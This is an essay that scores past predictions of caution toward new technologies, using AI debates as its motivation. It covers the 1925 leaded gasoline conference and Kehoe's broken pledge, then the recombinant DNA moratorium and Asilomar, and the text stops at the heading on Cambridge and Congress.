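# How well past predictions of caution toward new technologies held up

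## What counts as a prediction of caution

Arguments about a new technology often rest on a forecast of how carefully people will treat it. Some people expect companies to test the product, regulators to limit it, and somebody to stop it if it proves harmful, while others expect it to spread regardless. Both forecasts are now common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where much depends on whether developers and governments would hold back a system they had reason to fear. People made both kinds of forecast about earlier technologies, including leaded gasoline, genetic engineering and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and enough time has passed to check many of those forecasts.

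In an April 1925 speech, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that caution toward leaded gasoline would come late, with the fuel in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognized the danger (quoted in Mielke, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, 2018). In May, Robert Kehoe, a physician who spoke for the industry, predicted that caution would come as soon as it was needed. He told a federal conference that sales would end "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, and added, "Of that there is no question" (US Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925).

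A *prediction of caution*, such as Kehoe's, is a statement made before the outcome is known that some institution will test, limit, delay or stop a technology because of its risks. A *prediction of recklessness*, such as Henderson's, is a statement made in advance that people will use a technology, or that it will spread, despite its risks. Kehoe and Henderson disagreed about *restraint*, which means not building, using or spreading a technology, or doing so more slowly, because of its risks and while giving up something of value. A firm that drops a product because nobody buys it has not shown restraint, and neither has a hospital that puts off buying a machine because it ran out of money.

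### Where the predictions come from

A *pledge* is a prediction of caution that an institution makes about its own conduct. A company knows its own intentions best, but it also gains the most when the public believes its promise. Corporate climate targets are unusually easy to check because they come with a number and a date. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms that had set targets for 2020. About 61% met them, 9% missed, and 31% never disclosed the result. Announcing a target brought firms better press and environmental ratings, but missing one brought no measurable penalty. The media covered only three of the 88 misses, and in all three the firm had already admitted the failure.

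Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives an example from the missing third. The airline Finnair's financial statements for 2020 didn't mention its 2020 target but did contain new ones for 2025 and 2045. Some firms in the missing third had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. But among the firms in this group whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from the firms' own emissions data, 63% would have missed their targets. Most firms in the whole sample met theirs, which counts in favor of pledges. However, a promise to withdraw a profitable product if it proves harmful is harder to keep, and it usually has no number or date.

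A regulator's prediction of caution can be biased if it relies on industry pledges. At the 1925 conference, Surgeon General H. S. Cumming was "quite certain, from assurances given" that no compulsory measures would be necessary if leaded gasoline turned out to be dangerous. His prediction repeated the industry's promise, so counting the two separately would count the same evidence twice.

Officials also have a motive to prevent panic, as Britain's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) shows. By 2000 the human form of the disease had killed, or was killing, more than 80 people. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that the government had not lied. It had believed the risk to people was remote and was "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry found that officials repeatedly told people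 beef was safe, but did not tell them when the perceived likelihood of transmission to humans changed. Officials also kept citing a lack of evidence when nobody was looking for it. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, scientists identified BSE in 1986, but the research meant to confirm that cows did not pass it to their calves began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. These assurances were about a hazard rather than anyone's future conduct, but an official who is anxious to keep people calm has the same reason to promise that the government would act in time.

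Experts' forecasts look more disinterested, and sometimes they are, but few experts expect anyone to check them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little. The forecasts he examined were often too vague to score, rarely came with a stated degree of confidence, and mostly had no plan for checking them later. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use at some point between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Predictions that a technology will be "adequately tested" or put to "responsible use" are vague in the same way. Critics have a bias too. They may predict that caution won't come in order to provoke it, and if they succeed, their prediction will be wrong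 even though it may have helped.

Some predictions of caution are undefended assumptions within an argument, such as that no one would be foolish enough to sell a new technology untested. In the histories of asbestos, benzene and the industrial chemicals called PCBs, the European Environment Agency inferred an assumption that any harm would become apparent on its own, in time for people to correct it. Such assumptions may be the least reliable source of predictions, since nobody states them, says how confident they are in them or answers for them afterwards. They are also easy to attribute to people who never held them, so it seems fair to score one only where the argument fails without it.

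### Four things "caution" can mean

Predictions of caution differ in the kind of caution they predict. *Testing before use* means checking a product for harm before it reaches the public. *Limiting use* means selling it only for some purposes, in some places or to some people. *Stopping on evidence of harm* means withdrawing it once harm is discovered. *Keeping rules in force* means still enforcing the restrictions years after the public has lost interest.

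A halt may be a *moratorium*, an agreed or ordered stop to some activity, usually temporary. Rules may come from a government or from *self-regulation*, in which an industry or profession sets and enforces its own rules. Either can pass any of the four tests.

Testing and stopping differ largely in the *burden of proof*, meaning whether the maker must show that a product is safe or the critic must show that it is harmful. At the 1925 conference, Joseph Aub of Harvard wanted proof that the lead in exhaust was not poisonous before the fuel went back on the market. Kehoe offered to stop once somebody proved that it was poisonous. The amount of proof required also matters. The European Environment Agency lists levels from "scientifically based suspicion" to "beyond reasonable doubt", and a company that pledges to stop when someone shows harm, but chooses the level itself, can keep selling for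 a very long time without technically breaking its word.

A society can pass some of the four tests and fail others, as an invented case shows. Suppose a company develops a spray that keeps cut fruit fresh. It feeds the spray to rats for two years, finds nothing wrong, and starts selling it in 1960. No authority restricts the spray, and by 1965 sprayed fruit is in school lunches. A hospital reports kidney damage in 1970, and a second team confirms the link in 1971. The government bans the spray in 1984, but three years later a new government repeals the ban to please fruit growers, and sales resume. This society tested the spray before use, but it did not limit its use, took thirteen years to ban it after the link was confirmed, and did not keep the ban.

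### Setting predictions against outcomes

Any prediction of either kind, once the outcome is in, falls into one of four cells.

| | Institutions showed caution | Institutions showed recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone predicted caution** | Trust that proved justified | Trust that proved misplaced |
| **Someone predicted recklessness** | Alarm that proved misplaced | Alarm that proved justified |

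A collection of broken promises fills only the top right-hand cell. However long it grows, readers cannot tell from it how many promises were kept, or how often people who expected the worst were wrong. The bottom row matters even to a reader who cares only about predictions of caution, because if institutions usually behave recklessly whatever anyone predicts, the failures in the top row reflect how institutions behave rather than any special naivety in the people who trusted them.

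A *reference class is* the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to the present one to learn from. A *base rate* is the share of cases in a reference class in which a given outcome occurred. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because people are more likely to remember and count some cases than others. In an example from Muehlhauser, writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it does not work list a few that failed badly.

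The best-known collection of ignored warnings, the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume of case studies, has the same problem. It contained only "false negatives", cases in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless action against something harmless, but received none they thought suitable. The agency later acknowledged this gap and commissioned a chapter to fill it. Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 alleged cases of needless regulation for that chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. About a third turned out to involve real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Only four were judged to be false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. Four is probably a low count, because so many cases were undecided and a case qualified only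 if scientists had at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist.

Those four also show why calling a prediction of caution "right" means only that the forecast was accurate, not that the policy was good. In 1976 the US government acted against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and its measures led to some deaths. Anyone who had predicted that officials would act on the warning would still have been right. Likewise, "recklessness" means only that use went ahead despite the risks people saw at the time, even though those risks occasionally turn out not to be real.

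### The scorecard

People who review old predictions without agreed rules can reach opposite conclusions. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the writer Dan Luu found futurists' track record quite bad, contrary to earlier reviewers. A *scorecard* sets the rules beforehand. It summarizes a case at the end, recording who predicted what and when, how confidently, the test applied, the lag and the verdict. It states confidence in the speaker's own words. Muehlhauser notes that terms such as "possibly" and "likely" cover hugely different degrees of belief, so turning them into percentages would add precision the speaker never supplied.

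The *lag* is the number of years between credible evidence of harm and effective action. Evidence is credible here once it gives informed people of the time reasonable grounds for concern. Action is effective once it cuts use or exposure, so an announcement alone does not count. In the European Environment Agency's case studies, effective action often came decades after the first credible warning, and in a few cases more than a century after. But the editors chose those cases because the response was slow or absent, so they are weak evidence of the typical lag.

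Each prediction gets one of five *verdicts* on how it came out. A prediction is *right* if the actor it named did what it described within the time it allowed. It is *right but late* if the conduct came only after that time. If the prediction gave no time, a lag of more than five years counts as late; this cutoff is arbitrary but is the same for every case. A prediction is *partly right* if it held for some of the places, actors or uses it mentioned and failed for others. It is *wrong* if the time for the conduct came and the conduct did not take place. It is *still open* if the deadline lies ahead, the condition it depends on has not yet arisen, or the evidence is still disputed. Predictions of recklessness get the same five verdicts.

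For the fruit spray, a scorecard might read as follows.

| Who and when | Prediction | Stated confidence | Test | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company, 1957 | It will test the spray before selling it | "We guarantee it" | Testing before use | None | Right |
| Health ministry, 1960 | Schools will not serve sprayed fruit | "No doubt" | Limiting use | None | Wrong |
| Consumer group, 1960 | Sprayed fruit will reach schools unchecked | "Likely" | Limiting use | None | Right |
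| A toxicologist, 1962 | The spray will come off the market if it proves harmful | "Surely" | Stopping on evidence of harm | 13 years | Right but late |
| A newspaper, 1984 | The ban will last | Not stated | Keeping rules in force | None | Wrong |

If the company itself had pledged in 1962 to withdraw the spray, the verdict on that pledge would be "wrong". The spray did come off the market, but only because the government forced it off, and a pledge is judged by what the one who made it does.

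### Two rules against hindsight

People who score an old prediction already know the outcome, which may bias their judgment. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003). Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some of them were first told which outcome had supposedly occurred. Those who knew only the background gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who had been told that the British won gave 57%. The estimates shifted in the same direction in all 24 comparisons. Hearing that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds readers gave it, and they were largely unaware of the change.

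Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Another experiment, in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found a gap similar to the original, with people rating the actual outcome about 61% likely in hindsight and 50% in foresight. The effect is probably real but less dependable than its fame suggests, and guarding against it takes little effort.

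One rule is to use the words spoken at the time, because later retellings tend to make a hedged forecast sound certain or drop the condition that a promise depended on. Kehoe promised that the industry would stop if someone showed that leaded gasoline was an actual danger, and he should be scored on that promise. He did not say that leaded gasoline was safe or that the industry would stop if people worried about it.

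The other rule is to judge by the evidence available at the time. This determines when the lag begins and how much blame a failed forecast deserves. Mielke points out that before the 1940s nobody could measure lead in quantities small enough to understand how the additive affected health. It would be unfair to fault the officials of 1925 for missing what only later instruments could detect, but reasonable to ask what they did with the warnings that Henderson and Aub gave them in person.

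## Leaded gasoline, 1922 to 2021

In a gasoline engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark ignites it. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work out of the same fuel, but the gasoline of the early 1920s burned badly under high compression. At full load, as on a steep hill, the mixture could burn sixty or seventy times faster than normal, making a noise drivers called *knock*. Knock could damage the engine, and it kept manufacturers from selling more efficient engines.

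Engineers at General Motors looked for a fuel additive that would stop the knock. Charles Kettering, who led the work, described the search at the May 1925 federal conference on leaded gasoline, whose proceedings the US Public Health Service printed. Iodine worked at a concentration of about 3% and aniline at about 2%, but neither was available in large enough quantities. In December 1921 the team tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid that dissolves in gasoline, and found that one part in 1,300 was enough. The lead fouled the spark plugs, so the engineers added a bromine compound that carried it out through the exhaust and into the street.

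Warnings about leaded gasoline came before it went on sale. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, the historians Rosner and Markowitz quote a letter of October 1922 in which the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". People making the lead additive had already suffered severe lead poisoning, and Clark expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use should show whether there was a risk. He proposed relying on industry for data.

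In December 1922 Surgeon General H. S. Cumming asked the chairman of DuPont, which was to manufacture the lead additive, whether anyone had considered public health. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data. He expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. Sales began on February 1, 1923.

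### The company veto and the deaths at Bayway

General Motors realized that few people would trust a study it ran itself, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to do one. Rosner and Markowitz describe three versions of the contract. In September 1923 the company asked the bureau not to issue the usual press and progress reports. In June 1924 it obtained the right to see manuscripts before publication for "comment and criticism". Two months later the new Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, had the word "approval" added, which gave it a veto over a government study of its own product. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case a newspaper got hold of one.

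In late October 1924, workers making the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and have tremors. Five of the 49 men died within days, and 35 more had severe symptoms. Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring instructions and washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters. He had spent part of the previous year recovering from lead poisoning. Men had also died at plants in Ohio and elsewhere in New Jersey. At the 1925 conference, Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labor group, put the total at 11 deaths and 149 poisonings.

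The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings. Its staff had exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons to exhaust 188 times over about eight months and found no lead stored in their bodies. They called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, the Harvard expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and let no lead dust collect (Kovarik, *Ethyl*, 2005). New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel despite the findings.

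The industry showed some restraint of its own. Filling stations had been mixing the concentrated additive into gasoline themselves, often splashing it on their workers. After Bayway, Ethyl withdrew about 17,000 of the small pumps they used and moved the mixing to bulk depots. It suspended sales altogether on May 5, 1925. Rosner and Markowitz date the suspension to the end of the conference on May 20, but Ethyl's sales manager told the conference that sales had stopped on May 5, and the committee that later studied the fuel gave the same date.

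The company stopped selling before anyone had proved that the public was in danger. Its representative E. W. Webb said that the board had acted unanimously and "without any pressure whatsoever", after learning that prominent scientists disagreed about the hazard. Kettering later recalled that the partners had been "in a blue funk" and that the directors were very much afraid. Several bans were already in force and newspapers were writing about "looney gas", so it is hard to know how much the company was acting out of caution and how much it was protecting its business.

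### The conference of May 20, 1925

Cumming opened the conference by explaining that no federal law let the Public Health Service control the additive's sale, even if it proved harmful. Restrictions fell under the "police power" of states and cities, their authority to compel people in order to protect public health. Cumming assured the conference that nobody would need this power, but New York State's health commissioner pointed out later that day that New York City was already using it.

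Robert Kehoe, the industry's physician, had examined 30 men exposed to leaded gasoline or its exhaust, most of them for two years or more, and found no signs of lead poisoning. But his laboratory found similar amounts of lead in the excreta of ten exposed men and ten men from a city where the fuel had never been sold. His untreated guinea pigs also contained as much lead as the treated ones, probably because staff had stored returned cans of the additive in the same room. Joseph Aub of Harvard said normal people had no lead in their excreta. David Edsall, also of Harvard, thought Kehoe's results on the men had to be set aside because something had gone wrong with the comparison group. Kehoe agreed his data were not conclusive.

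He then pledged to stop sales at once if an actual danger was "shown as the result of this discussion". He added that a material so useful for saving fuel should not be discarded "on the basis of opinions".

Two estimates made that day indicated the possible scale of the hazard. The physiologist Yandell Henderson based his on carbon monoxide, which he and a colleague had already measured in city streets. By his figures, a car burning leaded gasoline gave off about 1 milligram of lead for every 0.8 liters of carbon monoxide. The air in heavy traffic held about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000. Someone breathing 4,000 to 5,000 liters of that air in ten hours would take in 0.4 to 0.5 liters of carbon monoxide and about half a milligram of lead. Henderson cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. Street air alone would supply half of that,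 and painters and printers already had lead in their bodies from their work.

Henderson assumed that all of the lead left the car and stayed in the air. In the Bureau of Mines' tests, only about 28% of the lead stayed suspended, which would cut his figure to about 0.14 milligrams. Henderson thought lead dust would linger in the street after the carbon monoxide had dispersed, which would raise the figure again.

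Kettering expected Americans to burn 15 billion gallons of gasoline the following year. Aub calculated that if all of it were leaded, cars would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country. That is about three grams per gallon, which fits the dose of additive then in use. Aub was not certain that this would poison anyone, but he wanted proof of safety first.

Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for Ethyl, argued for going ahead. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of gasoline go 50% further, at a time when the government was worried about running out of oil. He thought abandoning it merely out of fear would be an "unheard-of blunder". Others argued that experience so far was reassuring. Henry Vaughan, who ran public health in Detroit, had arranged interviews with 170 men who handled the fuel or the additive. Nine had fallen ill over an average of 11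 months, and only one had blamed the gasoline, a claim he later withdrew. Henderson replied to such surveys that hardly any ordinary doctor would recognize slight lead poisoning from inhaled lead. The fuel had also had little chance to do harm, because by May 1925 drivers had bought only about 300 million gallons, less than 3% of the gasoline Kettering expected Americans to burn in 1925 alone.

The industry also claimed to have no good substitute. Hamilton did not believe it, and Kovarik shows that General Motors and Standard Oil knew of several alternatives, including blends with alcohol or benzene. Howard himself told the conference that benzene blends had made up 70% of the motor fuel sold in Baltimore in 1923, though he was citing benzene as another cumulative poison in gasoline. Benzene is toxic, so switching to it would have carried risks too, but alcohol was a safer option.

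The conference ended in an argument over a resolution. Two health experts proposed that a committee study the hazard and that sales remain suspended until it reported. Francis Patterson, who headed industrial hygiene for the state of Pennsylvania, objected that nobody could study the fuel's effects on people if nobody was using it. The sponsors answered that researchers could get fuel for testing without a return to general sale. Howard was inclined to agree that sales should stay suspended, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so. The final resolution merely endorsed "as wise" the company's decision to suspend sales temporarily. It also required that the investigation be funded only with public money, and it left the decision to resume sales with the company.

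Rosner and Markowitz place Henderson's prediction at this conference too, including his explanation that caution would come late because poisoning would develop so gradually. His remarks in the printed proceedings do not include the prediction. Mielke places it in an April speech, which fits a *New York Times* article of April 22, 1925, that Rosner and Markowitz also cite. Henderson probably made the prediction about a month before Kehoe made his pledge.

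### Seven months to settle a slow poison

Cumming appointed seven experts, including Edsall. The conference had asked for an answer by January 1 if possible. The experts commissioned a study of 252 men in Ohio, divided into five groups.

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded gasoline | 57 |
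| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

The design was sensible for finding out whether the fuel was making adult workers ill after about two years. The factory workers showed the effects of serious exposure, and the men who used unleaded gasoline provided a baseline. The investigators found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious cases of lead poisoning. In January 1926, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if proper regulations controlled its sale and use. Sales resumed that year.

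The committee (Howell and colleagues) acknowledged that it had studied few men for a short time, and that wider use might create very different conditions. It warned that even the slight buildup of lead it had seen in the men's bodies might eventually cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease. It wanted the research to continue under the Surgeon General, with money from Congress, and said it "must not be allowed to lapse". The study included no children, who later turned out to be the most vulnerable.

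The committee also had to estimate how much lead would end up in city air. One member, Reid Hunt of Harvard, made a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms per cubic meter, based on an Ethyl laboratory test in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik compares this with a government survey around 1961 that found 1.4 to 25 micrograms in three cities. (Kovarik prints milligrams, which must be a mistake, since 25 milligrams would give a person more than 100 times Henderson's poisonous dose in ten hours.) Hunt's estimate was therefore at least 70 times too low. Henderson's half a milligram works out at about 110 micrograms per cubic meter, more than four times the highest reading in the survey. Henderson had overestimated, but Hunt's figure, which the committee's reassuring verdict relied on, was much further off.

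### How the burden of proof delayed action

Congress did not fund the research the committee wanted. In 1928 Kehoe wrote that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for the work to continue under the supervision of the Public Health Service. He did the work himself and found no evidence of a hazard. For the next four decades he was both a professor at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director, and his laboratory did most of the research on lead and health.

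The industry had promised to stop selling leaded gasoline if someone showed it was dangerous, and then paid for most of the research that could have shown this. Ethyl could benefit from this arrangement without falsifying anything, because the fuel stayed on sale until somebody settled the question. Harm from exhaust lead was also unusually hard to prove. Edsall had warned in 1925 that far more people would suffer vague ill health than recognizable lead poisoning, and a doctor who saw a tired, anemic patient had no particular reason to suspect car exhaust.

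Kehoe's theory made harm even harder to prove, because anyone who claimed that ordinary exposure was harmful had to show damage in people whom Kehoe, the leading authority, considered normal. He had been surprised to find lead in people who had never been near leaded gasoline, but he later argued that this lead was natural, that people had always absorbed some, and that the body could get rid of it. He believed that lead was harmless below a threshold, which he set at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults. Kovarik reports that this remained the standard for diagnosing lead poisoning until 1980.

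Bad faith probably does not explain all of the delay. Early instruments were limited, so independent researchers might also have missed the harm for years. Kehoe's rule put the burden of proof on those who claimed harm, which kept leaded gasoline on the market while the evidence was lacking. Aub's rule would have kept it off the market during that time, which would have meant needlessly expensive fuel or less powerful engines if the danger had turned out to be imaginary.

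### From Clair Patterson to the last pump

Clair Patterson, who challenged Kehoe, was a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While estimating the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, he found that lead from the air, water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued in a paper that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He said earlier researchers had mistaken typical levels for natural ones. If he was right, Kehoe's "normal" people were also contaminated, and comparing them with exposed workers gave little evidence about safety.

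Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publishing the paper so that others could demolish its conclusions. In 1966 both men testified before a Senate committee, where Kehoe maintained that leaded gasoline was not a public health problem. According to Kovarik, Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job. Arctic ice cores and ocean sediments later supported his conclusions.

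In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered large filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline from the following year, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in the rest. The reductions were meant to protect health, but stations had to offer unleaded fuel because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were fitting to new cars to clean up other pollutants. Part of the decline in leaded gasoline therefore came from protecting equipment rather than from caution about lead.

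Ethyl sued to stop the health rule. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld it and ruled that the EPA could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm. This largely reversed the burden of proof that had applied since 1925. The judges wrote that people had begun "only recently" to appreciate the danger of unregulated changes to the environment. Kovarik notes that none of the lawyers in the case had known about the 1920s fight over leaded gasoline.

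The EPA limited leaded gasoline to a tenth of a gram of lead per gallon in 1986, and a complete US ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Kovarik is therefore mistaken in saying that leaded gasoline had left the US market by 1986. In August 2021 the UN Environment Programme announced that Algeria, the last country selling leaded gasoline for cars, had stopped in July. It estimated that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

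Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 points each on average. The estimate covers lead from every source, though gasoline was a major one. Such totals depend heavily on how researchers convert blood lead levels into lost IQ points or deaths, so they indicate the rough scale of the damage better than its exact size.

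### What Kehoe's pledge left open

Kehoe pledged an immediate stop if leaded gasoline was dangerous, but he didn't say who would decide whether it was. The decision might have fallen to Ethyl's board, the Surgeon General, a committee of scientists or a court, and in 1925 each could have answered differently. Cumming's committee came closest to having that authority, but it dissolved after one report, and nobody was responsible for reopening the question when Patterson published his findings.

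Kehoe did not say how much evidence would be enough to stop sales, and the company's representatives gave different answers at the same conference. Kehoe wanted someone to show an "actual danger". Howard would accept only proof, "not fears but facts". Webb said the company had told the Surgeon General that it would stop if there was "any indication of a public hazard". By Webb's standard, the industry could hardly have resumed sales in 1926, because the committee that cleared the fuel also described ways it might prove dangerous.

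It was also unclear how long the promise would last and whom it would bind. The phrase "as the result of this discussion" could mean that Kehoe was promising to respond only to that day's evidence. In 1962, before the strongest evidence arrived, General Motors and Standard Oil sold Ethyl to investors who had never made the promise. DuPont, a partner in the leaded gasoline venture, later made a similar promise about CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

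### Scorecard

The lag starts in May 1925, when Edsall concluded from the conference data that a hazard clearly existed, though he could not say how large it was. It ends in the mid-1970s, when federal rules began to cut the use of lead. The 1925 suspension reduced exposure, but it lasted only months and affected a fuel few drivers used. Counting from Clark's warning in 1922 would add about three years.

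Kehoe's pledge is rated "wrong". By 1976 the EPA had found a danger and a court had upheld the finding, but the company had fought the rule instead of stopping. The earlier suspension doesn't change the verdict, though it shows that the industry could stop quickly when it wanted to. If the pledge covered only the evidence presented that day, its condition was arguably never met, and the verdict would be "still open". But Kehoe also said that acting on facts would "continue to be our attitude", which sounds like a lasting commitment.

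Cumming was wrong because companies had to be compelled to stop selling leaded gasoline. Henderson's forecast was accurate, since by Kovarik's figures about 90% of all US gasoline was leaded from 1930 to 1976, and the government acted only near the end of that period. Henderson also told reporters in 1924 that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among passersby. That warning was exaggerated, and people remember it much less than his forecast. It gets no score because it was a claim about the hazard rather than about anyone's conduct.

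| Who and when | Prediction | Stated confidence | Test | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Kehoe for the industry, May 1925 | The industry will stop sales at once if someone shows an actual danger to the public | "Of that there is no question" | Stopping on evidence of harm | About 50 years | Wrong |
| Surgeon General Cumming, May 1925 | No compulsory measures will be necessary if leaded gasoline proves harmful | "Quite certain" | Stopping on evidence of harm | About 50 years | Wrong |
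| Yandell Henderson, April 1925 | Leaded gasoline will be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognize the danger | Not stated | Limiting use | About 50 years | Right |

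## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1983

The biologists who learned to splice genes postponed some of their own experiments before the work was known to have harmed anyone. Leaded gasoline had gone on sale half a century earlier, before anyone had studied its effects on the public.

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. An enzyme cuts the DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs and leaves short "sticky" ends, which pair with the ends of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A second enzyme seals the join. The researcher usually splices the foreign gene into a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome, and gets a bacterium to take it up. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene each time it divides, a process biologists call *cloning* the gene.

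*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces much of the recombinant DNA method to graduate students at Stanford University. Janet Mertz and a colleague showed in 1972 that sticky ends made DNA easy to splice. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, got spliced plasmids to multiply in the bacterium *E. coli*. By October, working with the Stanford student John Morrow, they had done the same with a frog gene.

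*E. coli* lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria. In 1971 Mertz had planned to give it genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, to object. Pollack feared that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer genes. Genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance might spread in the same way. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), an essay by the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter.

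### The Berg letter and Asilomar

Scientists who heard about Cohen and Boyer's results at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg. In a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Researchers could still splice other animal DNA, though not "lightly". The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

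The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. Unlike Kehoe with leaded gasoline, they stopped without waiting for proof of danger.

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of altering human genes and of military uses. The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with safeguards matched to the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of physical protection.

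| Risk | Main precautions, each level adding to the one above |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| Moderate | Gloves, and air pressure low enough that air flows into the laboratory rather than out |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air |

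They also recommended *biological containment*, which means using bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory and plasmids that cannot move to other cells. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning toxin genes and the DNA of highly dangerous germs.

The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules on the day the conference ended. In mid-1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, with physical containment levels from P1, the least strict, to P4. The guidelines applied to researchers who took federal money, which left out private companies.

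### Trust and distrust in 1973 to 1977

Edward Ziff, an American biologist working in Britain, publicly warned about the new research in October 1973. *A DNA danger* (Dixon, 1973) reports that he still expected a conscientious scientific community to take full precautions. Niels Reimers, who was seeking a patent on gene splicing for Stanford, wrote that the main safeguard against misuse was "the responsible conduct of the international scientific community". Reimers had a financial reason to say so, while Ziff was drawing attention to a problem in his own field.

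The best-known critics mostly objected to the research itself. Dixon (1975) reported in *Tinkering with genes* that Robert Sinsheimer, head of the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, said in August 1975 that mankind "had not yet earned the right to try it". The biochemist Erwin Chargaff questioned whether scientists should override "evolutionary wisdom", a phrase that Time's *Doomsday* (1977) repeated. In these remarks, neither man predicted how scientists would behave.

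Sinsheimer came closer to a prediction in October 1976, when he supported a petition to make the NIH guidelines binding on everyone. The research needed little equipment or money, so he saw "no reason to believe" that it would stay in large institutions or companies with proven records of responsibility. Berg accused him of campaigning against the research while seeking funds for a containment laboratory to do it in. In 1977 the Coalition for Responsible Genetics, backed by environmentalists and several eminent scientists, argued that commercial interests might undermine the guidelines because so much private work would fall outside them.

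### Cambridge and Congress

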